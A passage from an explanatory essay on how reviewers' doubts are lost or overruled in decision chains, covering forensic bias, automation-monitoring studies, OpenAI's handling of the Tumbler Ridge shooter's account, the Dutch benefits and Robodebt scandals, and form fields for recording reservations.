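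The court's expert knew the FBI's identification because his task was to review it, so his opinion is weaker evidence against copying than it first appears. But the Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's conclusion and still disagreed. They had not used the tiniest details, such as pores, that the FBI had relied on.

If the same resemblance misled all four examiners, their agreement was hardly stronger evidence than if three had copied the first, so the distinction makes little difference to someone counting signatures.

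Mayfield's background may also have made the examiners less likely to doubt the match. By the time of the Spanish report, they had learned that he was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the print had matched someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character in American television advertisements.

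### How bias passes between stages

Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, describes two ways in which bias can spread through a criminal case. In a "bias cascade", the same irrelevant information influences one stage after another. For example, an investigator at a crime scene may learn that the suspect has a criminal record and pass this on to the fingerprint examiner. (This is different from an information cascade, in which people follow others' choices because those choices are evidence.)

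In a "bias snowball", earlier conclusions influence each stage's conclusion, which then influences the next stage. A DNA examiner who knows that an eyewitness picked out the suspect may read an ambiguous sample as a match. The fingerprint examiner then hears about both the witness and the DNA result. At trial, the court counts the eyewitness twice, once through the testimony and again through the DNA result.

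Suppose the eyewitness and the DNA each have a likelihood ratio of 4. Together they raise a 10% probability to 64%. But if the examiner has already taken the eyewitness into account, the DNA conclusion has a ratio of 16, and a court that multiplies by 4 again for the eyewitness will arrive at 88%.

According to Dror, in April 2024 a circuit court in Oregon excluded testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions beforehand.

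In an earlier experiment, in 2006, Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match years before. They falsely told the examiners that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original conclusion. Five people is a very small sample, and few examiners ever receive such a strong hint.

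In 2009, the fingerprint examiners Glenn Langenburg and Pat Wertheim and the forensic scientist Christophe Champod published a larger study of the verification stage, with more reassuring results. Some participants received a supposed earlier conclusion before they compared the prints. Experts who received one gave fewer definite conclusions than the control group, and fewer wrong ones. Novices were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. The experts knew they were in a study, which may have made them more cautious than at work.

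Other practitioners object to treating context as a source of error. In 2021, Dror and colleagues reported an experiment in which forensic pathologists read about the death of a young child. The medical findings were the same in both versions, but in one, the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and in the other, the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Pathologists who read the first version were more likely to call the death a homicide. Dozens of forensic pathologists signed a letter of protest to the journal, arguing that pathologists must consider the circumstances of a death when deciding whether it was a homicide. Critics also pointed out that the experiment changed the child's race and the caregiver together, so it could not show which made the difference.

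This criticism applies more strongly to pathologists than to fingerprint examiners, since a criminal record is irrelevant to the shape of a ridge. Even relevant context can lead to double counting. A pathologist who considers information about the caregiver may be right more often, but a jury that then treats that information as a separate reason for suspicion will count it twice.

Dror says some of the resistance to his work comes from people's blindness to their own biases. That may be true of some critics, but it doesn't answer their arguments about which information is relevant.

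### Whether two people catch more mistakes than one

Adding a second person to watch an automated system may not reduce errors. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), which compared pairs with individuals in a simulated flight task. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report, and as likely to follow an automated instruction that other instruments contradicted. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow contradicted instructions but did not reduce missed events.

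One likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. A person may expect a partner to catch whatever they miss, or may think nobody will notice who did the checking. Experiments at the Technical University of Berlin have found social loafing among people who monitor automation, beginning with a study by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007.

*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes a later experiment, in which 46 participants monitored an automated process while doing other tasks. One group worked alone. Another was told that a crewmate was monitoring the same process, and a third was also told that the experimenters would track each person's monitoring and give feedback on it. Participants who expected a crewmate but no feedback cross-checked the automation significantly less than those in the other two groups. They were also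 more likely to miss unexpected failures. This suggests that people work harder at a shared check when they know someone will see their individual contribution. Cymek also tested social loafing and individual feedback in the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018).

People in these studies worked in parallel, but reviewers in a chain work in turn. *Lean Back or Lean In?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a review chain. In that study, 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot missed five defects towards the end of the task. Its partners found 3.3 of them on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched about as much of each board for about as long, so the robot's partners seem to have looked at defects without noticing them. Logging how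 long second reviewers spend on each file would not reveal this problem.

Reviewers would have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit of a second review completely. One reviewer in the example wrongly confirms 162 of the 810 wrong flags, or 20%. If a flag goes forward only when two independent reviewers confirm it, about 32 wrong ones get through. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30%, about 73 get through, which is still fewer than half as many as with one careful reviewer. Two reviewers let through as many wrong flags as one careful reviewer only when each wrongly confirms about 45%. However, requiring two confirmations also stops more right flags. Even two careful reviewers would forward only about 58 of the 90, compared with 72 for one.

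Shared weaknesses in the evidence are harder to overcome, because they affect careful reviewers too. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of an airliner in flight. The aviation industry had considered this practically impossible because it assumed that engines would fail independently.

Suppose that 81 of the wrong flags in the example come with an image so misleading that every reviewer confirms them. On the other 729, each reviewer makes independent mistakes and wrongly confirms one in nine, which is another 81. A single reviewer then still makes 162 wrong confirmations, but the results of adding reviewers are very different. (Right flags have an independent 80% chance of confirmation each time.)

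| Signatures on the flag | Right flags | Wrong flags | Actual probability that the flag is right | Probability if all errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 162 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 58 | 90 | 39% | 64% |
| 3 | 46 | 82 | 36% | 88% |

A flag with three signatures is slightly less likely to be right than a flag with two. The earlier reviews have already removed most of the independent mistakes, so the flags that everyone confirms are increasingly those with misleading images. A fourth signature based on the same image would make the flag even less likely to be right. A reviewer who found a different photograph, or checked where the suspect was that day, could catch mistakes that the first three were bound to repeat.

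## Cases in which staff concerns did not change the decision

After a disaster, it is especially hard to tell whether leaders overruled a concern or never heard it, because staff may remember their warnings as firmer than they were and leaders may remember hearing less than they did. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is now in a legal dispute of this kind.

### The ChatGPT account that OpenAI banned

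On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's review in a letter of 26 February to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. According to the letter, an automated system detected the user's account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

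O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user who is planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. She wrote that under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today.

O'Leary did not mention any disagreement among staff, although journalists had already reported it. In The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), people familiar with the matter said that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw a sign of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

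OpenAI has confirmed part of this. According to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), the company said that staff had considered a referral but determined that the conversations did not warrant one. CP24 also quotes a policy on OpenAI's website that lets the company refer a case if "human reviewers determine" that it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm. That wording suggests that the reviewers make the judgement, but the Journal's sources said that leaders made it and reviewers could only urge them to refer a case.

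Later retellings obscured the disagreement further. In *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes, citing the Journal, that a dozen staffers debated alerting the authorities but "ultimately decided not to". This account leaves out the leaders and makes it seem that the employees who wanted to call the police agreed not to.

### What the lawsuits allege

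In April 2026, victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes the complaint on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot and severely injured. Her lawyers allege that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that OpenAI's leaders chose only to deactivate the account. This claim is stronger than the Journal's report that only some of the employees wanted to tell the police. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on specific allegations, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026).

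Altman had apologised to the town a few days earlier for not alerting law enforcement, but the apology doesn't show who made the decision or what they knew.

Thirty more complaints followed in September. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. These complaints name the department that allegedly overruled the recommendation as the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision with Altman's approval. This is a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes to be true but does not know at first hand.

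Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators reported to him. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. Kwon also denied that public relations played any part. His denial contradicts the plaintiffs' account of who overruled the investigators, but in the statement NPR quotes, he does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral or who made the final decision.

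Tim Marple, a former member of the investigations team, told NPR that the case showed the danger of centralising authority over safety in a company like OpenAI. He worked there in 2024, so he can speak about the company's usual practices but not about what happened to this account.

None of these allegations has been proved. In November, OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss the lawsuits, which by then numbered 41. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. OpenAI's lawyers argue that the company had no duty to warn the police and that the duty the plaintiffs invoke applies to licensed psychotherapists.

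A ruling on that motion would not establish what happened inside OpenAI. When a US court considers whether to dismiss a case at this stage, it generally assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true and asks whether the conduct described would break the law. The court could therefore rule for either side whether or not leaders overruled the investigators.

On 3 December, Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep material from the chats sealed. She ordered the parties to file the complaints publicly by 8 December, blacking out only a name and practical instructions for making weapons, as Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports. The parties must still negotiate what to black out in the complete logs. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its policies and its dealings with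 Van Rootselaar. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The chat logs will show what the reviewers could have read in June 2025, but the court will need the company's internal messages to learn what the reviewers told their leaders.

### Why the concern had no effect

If the Journal's sources are right, employees voiced their concern despite the reluctance that keeps many reviewers silent, and at least some version of it reached the people who decided. Three explanations remain for why it did not change the decision, and each would leave different evidence in OpenAI's files.

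| Explanation | What the decision-maker received | What the decision-maker answered |
|---|---|---|
| Lost on the way | A summary without the reviewers' reasons for alarm | Nothing about those reasons |
| Heard and rejected | The reasons themselves | Why they were unconvincing, for instance because the chats read like fiction |
| Excluded by the threshold | The reasons themselves | That the case lacked something the rule required, such as signs of an imminent plan |

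The last two are easy to confuse because the decision-maker understands the concern in both. In a rejection, the decision-maker thinks the reviewers have overestimated the danger. When the threshold excludes a concern, the decision-maker may fully agree with it. Suppose a reviewer persuades everyone that the chance of violence is one in 50, compared with one in 10,000 for a typical flagged account. If the rule requires evidence of imminent planning, and the user has not mentioned a date or a weapon, the concern still does not meet the threshold.

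O'Leary wrote of credible and imminent "planning", but the spokeswoman who spoke to the Journal described the test as a credible and imminent "risk" of serious physical harm. The difference matters because a reviewer's sense that someone is dangerous is relevant to risk but may not count under a test for planning. Only the text in force in June 2025 could show whether the two phrases are loose descriptions of the same rule.

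O'Leary's statement about the revised criteria is the best public evidence that the threshold was decisive, because if the same account would now lead to a referral, the old criteria probably made the difference. But OpenAI concluded that the account would now be referred when it already knew about the shooting and had good reason to assure ministers that it had fixed the problem. Someone who applies flexible criteria to a known killer's account will almost certainly find that it meets them.

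Leaders may also have received only part of the staff's concerns, hearing that some employees wanted to call the police but not seeing the passages that worried them. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a September report by Mother Jones that conversations on the first account included discussion of an attack on a famous real shopping mall. If that is correct, it matters a great deal whether the leaders knew, because a conversation about a named place could still be fantasy but would have been harder to dismiss for lack of a target.

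The most likely explanation, based on the public evidence, is that leaders heard the concern but it counted for too little under the threshold. This explanation relies on anonymous sources and a letter OpenAI wrote after the shooting, so it could easily be wrong.

To settle the question, an investigator would need several documents from June 2025:

- the messages that the reviewers read, and any they could have opened but did not
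- each reviewer's recommendation and reasons, including those of reviewers who opposed a referral
- whatever the leaders received, whether that was the chats, a summary or an oral briefing
- the referral criteria in force that day
- the name of the person who decided, and that person's answer to those who disagreed

Reviewers' reasons for opposing a referral are easy to overlook. If ten of the dozen employees thought the chats were harmless, the leaders agreed with most of their staff. The same decision looks much worse if all of the trained investigators wanted to call the police and the opposition came from other departments.

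A record of overruled recommendations could also have helped OpenAI recheck past cases when its criteria changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that some of this work came before the shooting. She did not say when the new criteria took effect. If it was before 10 February, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts that staff had wanted to refer under the old criteria, but it would have needed a list of them.

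In April, OpenAI described its process more fully in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained staff assess flagged conversations in context and pass the most serious to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and sometimes the advice of mental health experts. The company did not say what happens when staff at one stage disagree with the decision at the next.

### Why a company might set a high threshold

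OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Both concerns are serious. People write fiction about murder and describe violent thoughts that frighten them, and some may stop asking for help if they expect a company to report what they write. A visit from armed officers can also be dangerous, particularly for someone in a mental health crisis.

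Human review does not always prevent a false report. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a medical appointment. Google's software flagged the images as child abuse, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, the *New York Times* reported in 2022.

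A large number of users makes the problem harder. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning a serious attack. A strict rule catches four of the ten and wrongly reports about 50 other people (one in two million). A looser rule catches eight and wrongly reports about 1,000 (one in 100,000). The looser rule finds four more attackers, but it also sends the police to about 950 more people who were not planning an attack. About one report in 126 would be right, compared with one in 14 under the strict rule, and the police might start to take all the reports less seriously.

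Some people would accept that downside to stop four attacks, particularly if the police could check each report discreetly, but others would not. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities, rather than leaving the decision to the companies. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, doubts that such regulation would help. He told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear, and that strict rules could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them.

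A general threshold also can't replace the judgment of a reviewer who has read the conversation. The calculation above assumes that everyone who meets the rule is equally likely to be dangerous, but a reviewer may have noticed something that sets one person apart. A company can keep a strict rule for ordinary cases and still take such observations into account in exceptional ones.

Anyone who judges the June decision now knows about Tumbler Ridge, and the chats that worried OpenAI's staff will seem more obviously threatening as a result. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had turned out. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

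It is useful to exclude evidence that the reviewers could not have seen, such as Van Rootselaar's second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Doing so also weakens part of OpenAI's defence. The company's lawyers say that she never mentioned the school in more than 10,000 messages, and that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November. Some of those messages date from after the June ban, so they cannot show whether the decision was reasonable when OpenAI made it. A reviewer can also correctly judge that someone is dangerous without knowing which building they will attack.

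Hindsight also affects which cases we hear about. OpenAI's staff may have urged referrals in many other cases where leaders declined and no harm followed. OpenAI has not published the number, and the leaders' caution would look more reasonable if there were 500 such cases than if there were three.

It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. According to the Journal, local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. They might have filed the referral without acting on it. But violent conversations are more alarming from someone with that history, and the reviewers did not have the police record when they judged the chats, which the police had not seen.

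### Sandra Palmen's memo on Dutch childcare benefits

Official inquiries into two government scandals had access to internal documents, which outsiders still lack in the OpenAI case. In the Netherlands, the tax authority's benefits service wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros in childcare benefits. The service used a risk-scoring model to select applications for manual checks. But the cases at the centre of the later inquiry began in 2014 with suspicions about a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Officials then stopped payments to about 300 families who used it.

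On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled in favour of one of the parents. Five days later Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the benefits service, wrote a memo on what the ruling meant for the other parents. She concluded that the service had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the families.

Palmen sent the memo to managers in the benefits service, and they did not follow her advice. She later told a parliamentary committee that after that she was no longer involved. Members of parliament questioned ministers about the affair for much of 2018 and 2019 without knowing that the service's own lawyer had reached this conclusion. The memo became public only in the autumn of 2020, when the committee held its hearings. The committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), appeared that December, and the government resigned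 the next month.

The managers who received the memo could have acted on this concern, so at best they overruled it and at worst they ignored it. The concern was lost to parliament, which had no chance to weigh it until 2020.

The memo was also unusually clear. Palmen was qualified to judge the legal question, put her conclusion in writing and recommended a remedy. A recent court ruling supported her. Her case shows that reviewers can be ignored even when they express their concerns well.

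The affair might not have ended sooner if the memo had gone higher. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, published a report on 232 of the same families and criticised their treatment as disproportionately harsh. Ministers had therefore heard much the same concern from another source, but they did not act on it for more than two years. The government agreed to compensate the families only after an advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner reported in November 2019.

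Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents in December 2024.

### Robodebt and the legal advice of 2014

The Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, the agency often spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

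This method, called income averaging, can produce a debt where none exists. Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$13,000, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads that total across the year's 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. The person correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the calculation shows A$500 of undeclared income in each of those fortnights. Australian law bases the benefit on what people earn in each fortnight, so an average alone could not establish a debt.

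The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and designed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. Before the scheme began, policy staff at Social Services asked the department's lawyers for advice. In December 2014, the lawyers advised in writing that debts calculated from averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, traced what happened next and reported in July 2023. In February 2015, Human Services gave the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, a written briefing on the proposed scheme. The briefing still mentioned Social Services' view that the law would have to change. Officials then prepared the proposal for cabinet ministers, who considered it the following month. The proposal stated that no change in the law was needed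 and did not mention income averaging.

The lawyers' concern thus reached the minister but not the cabinet. Its loss was almost impossible to detect because income averaging was also omitted, and a cabinet minister who did not know about the method had no reason to ask whether it was legal.

Holmes found that the proposal was apt to mislead and that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the findings about him and said he had relied on what his officials told him. A minister is normally entitled to do that, but Morrison had reason to ask because he had received two contradictory statements about the law within weeks.

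Staff who worked with the debts also raised concerns after the scheme began. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services in early 2017 to explain how the process produced wrong debts, but the scheme continued.

Lawyers objected again in August 2018, when the firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. The department left the opinion as a draft. Doubts can also be lost this way. A draft stays in the files, but officials can treat it as unfinished and avoid either following it or explaining why they disagree.

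The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its solicitor-general advised that doing so was unlawful. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts, claimed from about 433,000 people, at A$1.763 billion at least.

Robodebt therefore includes both kinds of failure. Cabinet ministers approved the scheme in 2015 without receiving a warning that officials had already written, but several officials who later kept it running knew about the legal problem.

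### How to tell a lost concern from an overruled one

The royal commission's method works for any chain that leaves documents. An investigator puts the handoff records in order and finds the last one that contains the concern and the first one that does not. The people who wrote and approved the later document can then explain the change. They may have had a good reason. For instance, someone may have answered the concern in the meantime, in which case the answer should be in the files.

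If the last document before the decision still contains the concern, the investigator has to find out whether the decision-maker understood it. A signature on a thick file is weak evidence that they did. A follow-up question about the concern, or a reply that restates it in the decision-maker's own words, is much stronger evidence. The lack of a written reply doesn't prove that the concern was lost, since leaders often settle such things in conversation.

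Accounts given later are less reliable. When a decision has ended badly, a leader usually has more reason to deny hearing a warning than to admit dismissing it. If lawyers can defend the decision as a reasonable judgement, the leader may instead claim to have weighed a concern that barely came up. Employees also have reasons to overstate how clearly they warned of the problem.

Asking what would have changed the decision distinguishes the possibilities fairly well. A leader at OpenAI who answered "a date and a weapon" would be describing a threshold. One who answered "nothing in chats like those" would have rejected the concern. If the answer was "a real place as the target", and the reviewers had found one that the leader never heard about, the concern was lost before it reached the leader. The answer is most useful if the leader writes it down on the day of the decision, as part of the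 reasons for overruling the staff who disagreed, because by the time a court asks, everyone knows which facts turned out to matter.

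## Fields that ask reviewers to state their reservations

A reviewer's doubt is more believable if the reviewer wrote it down before anyone knew the outcome. A reservation field on the handoff form gives reviewers a place to record their doubts. Whether the field works depends on how the question is worded, who can change the entry later, and who can read it.

### A form for a weak match

Suppose software matches a still from a shop's security video with a mugshot, and the first reviewer finds only weak evidence for the match. In the example from earlier sections, 173 of the 900 flags are like this, and 27 of them (16%) are right. The reviewer's form might look like this:

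| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Possible match. Needs more evidence before anyone acts. |
| Strength of evidence (strong, weak, none) | Weak. About one in six flags with this grade prove right. |
| Strongest reason this verdict may be wrong | The mugshot shows an attached earlobe. In the still the lobe seems to hang free, but a shadow covers its lower edge. |
| What would settle it | Footage from the door camera, which faces the man's left side. |
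| Did you open the original evidence? | Yes, the whole video as well as the still. |
| Software's other candidates | Ranks 2 to 5 checked. Ranks 6 to 20 not checked. |
| Where the man was that day | Not checked. |
| Submitted | 3 March, 14:10. Later changes appear below as dated additions. |

The institution would supply the "one in six" from its own records, so the reviewer only has to choose a grade.

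Asking reviewers for the strongest reason the verdict may be wrong could make them look for one, whereas a vaguer question such as "Any concerns?" lets a busy reviewer answer "no" without thinking. In 1980 the psychologists Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of their answers. People who wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong became less overconfident, while writing down a reason in its favour made no difference. The effect was modest and the questions were trivia, but the result suggests that the field could prompt doubts reviewers would not otherwise form.

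Fixed choices are quick to tick and easy to count, but an investigator who reads only "poor image quality" won't know to look at the earlobe. The sample form has a grade for sorting cases and a written sentence for whoever works on the case. The sentence suits a doubt about the evidence. Someone who objects to the decision itself needs something stronger, such as the US nuclear regulator's non-concurrence form.

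If the field is optional, reviewers may leave it blank because they had no doubts or because they had no time. In the example, reviewers confirm 234 flags, 61 on strong evidence and 173 on weak. If they wrote a reservation on every weak case, a confirmed flag without one would have a 74% chance of being right. If they wrote one on only 40% of the weak cases, the other 104 would look the same as the strong ones, and the chance would fall to 37%. A mandatory field avoids this problem if reviewers can answer "none". Otherwise, reviewers with no doubts have to invent one.

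Nobody appears to have published a trial of a mandatory reservation field in the review of automated flags. The nearest evidence comes from witnesses, intelligence analysts, content moderators and doctors, who fill in similar fields for other purposes.

### Recording confidence before it changes

In *Convicting the Innocent* (2011), the legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied the first 250 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after a conviction. Mistaken eyewitnesses helped convict 190 of them, and Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of these cases. Almost all the witnesses were certain in court, but in 92 of the trials (57%) the transcripts show that witnesses had earlier been unsure, or had at first picked someone else or nobody. Jurors could therefore have heard about the earlier doubts, but they also had a confident witness in front of them.

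Witnesses may not remember that they hesitated. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield, people watched a security video and then tried to pick out the gunman from photographs that did not include him. The experimenters then told some people they had identified the suspect. These people later recalled being more certain when they chose, and having a better view of the gunman, than people who received no feedback.

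Wells and other researchers therefore advise police to ask witnesses immediately how confident they are, and to have the lineup run by an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect. They used to recommend a confidence statement only after a positive identification. Forensic Magazine's *Improving Eyewitness Identification Key to Protecting Innocent People* reports that in 2020 they extended the recommendation to every witness, whether or not the witness picks the suspect. Review chains likewise need to record reviewers' confidence when they reject a flag as well as when they confirm one, because a hesitant rejection can be as important as a hesitant confirmation.

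Early confidence can also indicate accuracy. In 2017 John Wixted and Wells reviewed experiments with well-run lineups and found that witnesses who were highly confident at the first identification were right well over 90% of the time, while unsure witnesses were right much less often. Garrett and three psychologists replied that real lineups seldom meet these standards, and that courts could rely too much on confidence. In a national police survey published by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, more than half of the respondents did not know of the evidence that initial confidence predicts accuracy.

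A reviewer who learns that two colleagues agreed with the match may sincerely remember having had no serious doubts, which is a reason to lock a reservation on submission. But unlike a witness relying on memory, a reviewer can reopen the image and change their mind for a good reason. Dated additions let the reviewer record that change while keeping the original entry.

### Saying what the number measures

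After the intelligence failures over Iraq's weapons, Congress required US intelligence agencies to adopt standards for their analysis. The agencies issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised it in 2015. It directs analysts to state and explain how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. Analysts may not put the two in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule.

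The distinction applies to reviewers too. Two reviewers may both put the chance of a match at 16%, one after studying a sharp image and the other because the image shows almost nothing. A better image is much more likely to change the second reviewer's estimate than the first's.

A bare percentage can also mislead a reader who doesn't know what it includes. A reviewer with strong evidence might write "74%", meaning the probability that the flag is right. The decision-maker may take this as a judgement of the image alone and adjust again for how rare right flags are:

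$$\frac{25}{9} \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.31$$

which means a probability of 24%. One of the best cases in the office now looks like a poor one. The form can prevent this by asking for "the chance that this flag is right, allowing for how often such flags are wrong".

Words for probability have the same problem. Directive 203 defines "very unlikely" as 5–20% and "likely" as 55–80%, but readers don't necessarily follow the definitions. In a 2019 study of 924 people by Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, readers' interpretations agreed with the official ranges 32% of the time when the text contained only the words, and 66% of the time when the range followed each word in brackets. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, did not help much. A definition in a training manual will probably help even less, so the sample form puts "about one in six" next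 to "weak".

It is harder to say whether the directive has led to better decisions, because most of the assessments it governs are secret.

### Whether anyone opened the file

The sample form has a field for whether the reviewer opened the original evidence. In reports of suspected child sexual abuse material, the answer to a similar question can determine whether the next person may look at the evidence. US law requires online platforms to report such material to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). For each file, the platform can tick a box labelled "File Viewed by Company".

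The box matters because of the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires the police to get a warrant for a search but does not restrict private companies. If a platform employee has already opened a file, the police may open it too, since they will learn nothing beyond what the private search revealed. If software reported the file and nobody opened it, several courts require a warrant. NCMEC faces the same limit, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it is a governmental entity or agent. Getting a warrant can add days or weeks to an investigation, according to an article carried by AOL.

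Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford Internet Observatory report, and found that platforms use the box in different ways. The full question behind the label is whether the company viewed the "entire contents" of the file. Moderators at one platform stop a video as soon as they see abuse, partly for their own wellbeing, so the platform leaves the box blank and explains in a free-text field what the moderator saw. At other platforms, staff may view files in a system that has no step for ticking the box. Some platforms tick it for a file that nobody opened, because it matches one that an employee viewed, perhaps years earlier.

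A blank box can mean that nobody looked, that someone looked at part of the file, or that someone looked and the platform did not record it. In 2023 NCMEC sent US task forces 591,917 reports that included at least one file and enough information to act on. In 40% of them, the platform had not marked any file as viewed or publicly available. A moderator had probably viewed some of those files, but the police couldn't rely on that review.

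An employee of one platform told Grossman and colleagues that every viewing of an image harms the child in it again, and that the work burns out the most experienced staff. Where software recognises a known image with high confidence, a platform may therefore reasonably decide that nobody should have to look at it.

U.S. appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that nobody has opened but that exactly matches a known file. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits don't require one. The Ninth Circuit did in 2021, as did the Second Circuit in *United States of America v. Ryan M. Maher* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit joined them in March 2026.

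*United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (Pan, 2026), an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, describes what happened to one such note. Google's software sent 19 reports about Johnson's account, with a note that no employee had viewed the files. The detective who received them opened three or four videos anyway and drafted a warrant application for the rest of the account. A prosecutor who read the draft asked how Google reviews files, said the law was unclear, and told him to seek a warrant for the reported files first. The magistrate judge thought no warrant was necessary and declined to sign one.

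The appeals court did not settle the question. It noted that Google's tool also flags partial and altered copies, so an employee's earlier viewing of a similar video might not count as a viewing of Johnson's. But it upheld the conviction because the police had later relied in good faith on the magistrate judge's view. The notation had reached the detective intact but made no difference until a lawyer asked about the subject. A field of this kind needs an instruction, such as "Nobody has viewed this file. Ask a prosecutor before opening it."

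Since the Stanford report, Congress has required platforms to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days, which gives the police more time to get a warrant. An industry group has also published a free reporting guide. Pfefferkorn welcomed both changes in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), but still listed filling in the form accurately and consistently among the unfinished tasks.

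Software may now answer the question for some moderators. ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting*, the documentation for an open-source moderation tool called Coop, lists "true" as the value Coop sends for whether the company viewed each file. This may usually be correct, because reviewers classify every file before they submit a report. But if the value never changes, a moderator who stopped a video halfway can't use the field to report that.

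### A form that reversed the agent's meaning

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent, filled in a form to put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on four government watchlists. The form asked him to select the databases into which she should "NOT be entered", and he selected the ones he wanted her in. The trial judge's decision, *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (Alsup, 2014), found that this put her on the no-fly list, which Kelley had not intended, and left her off the lists he had meant to put her on.

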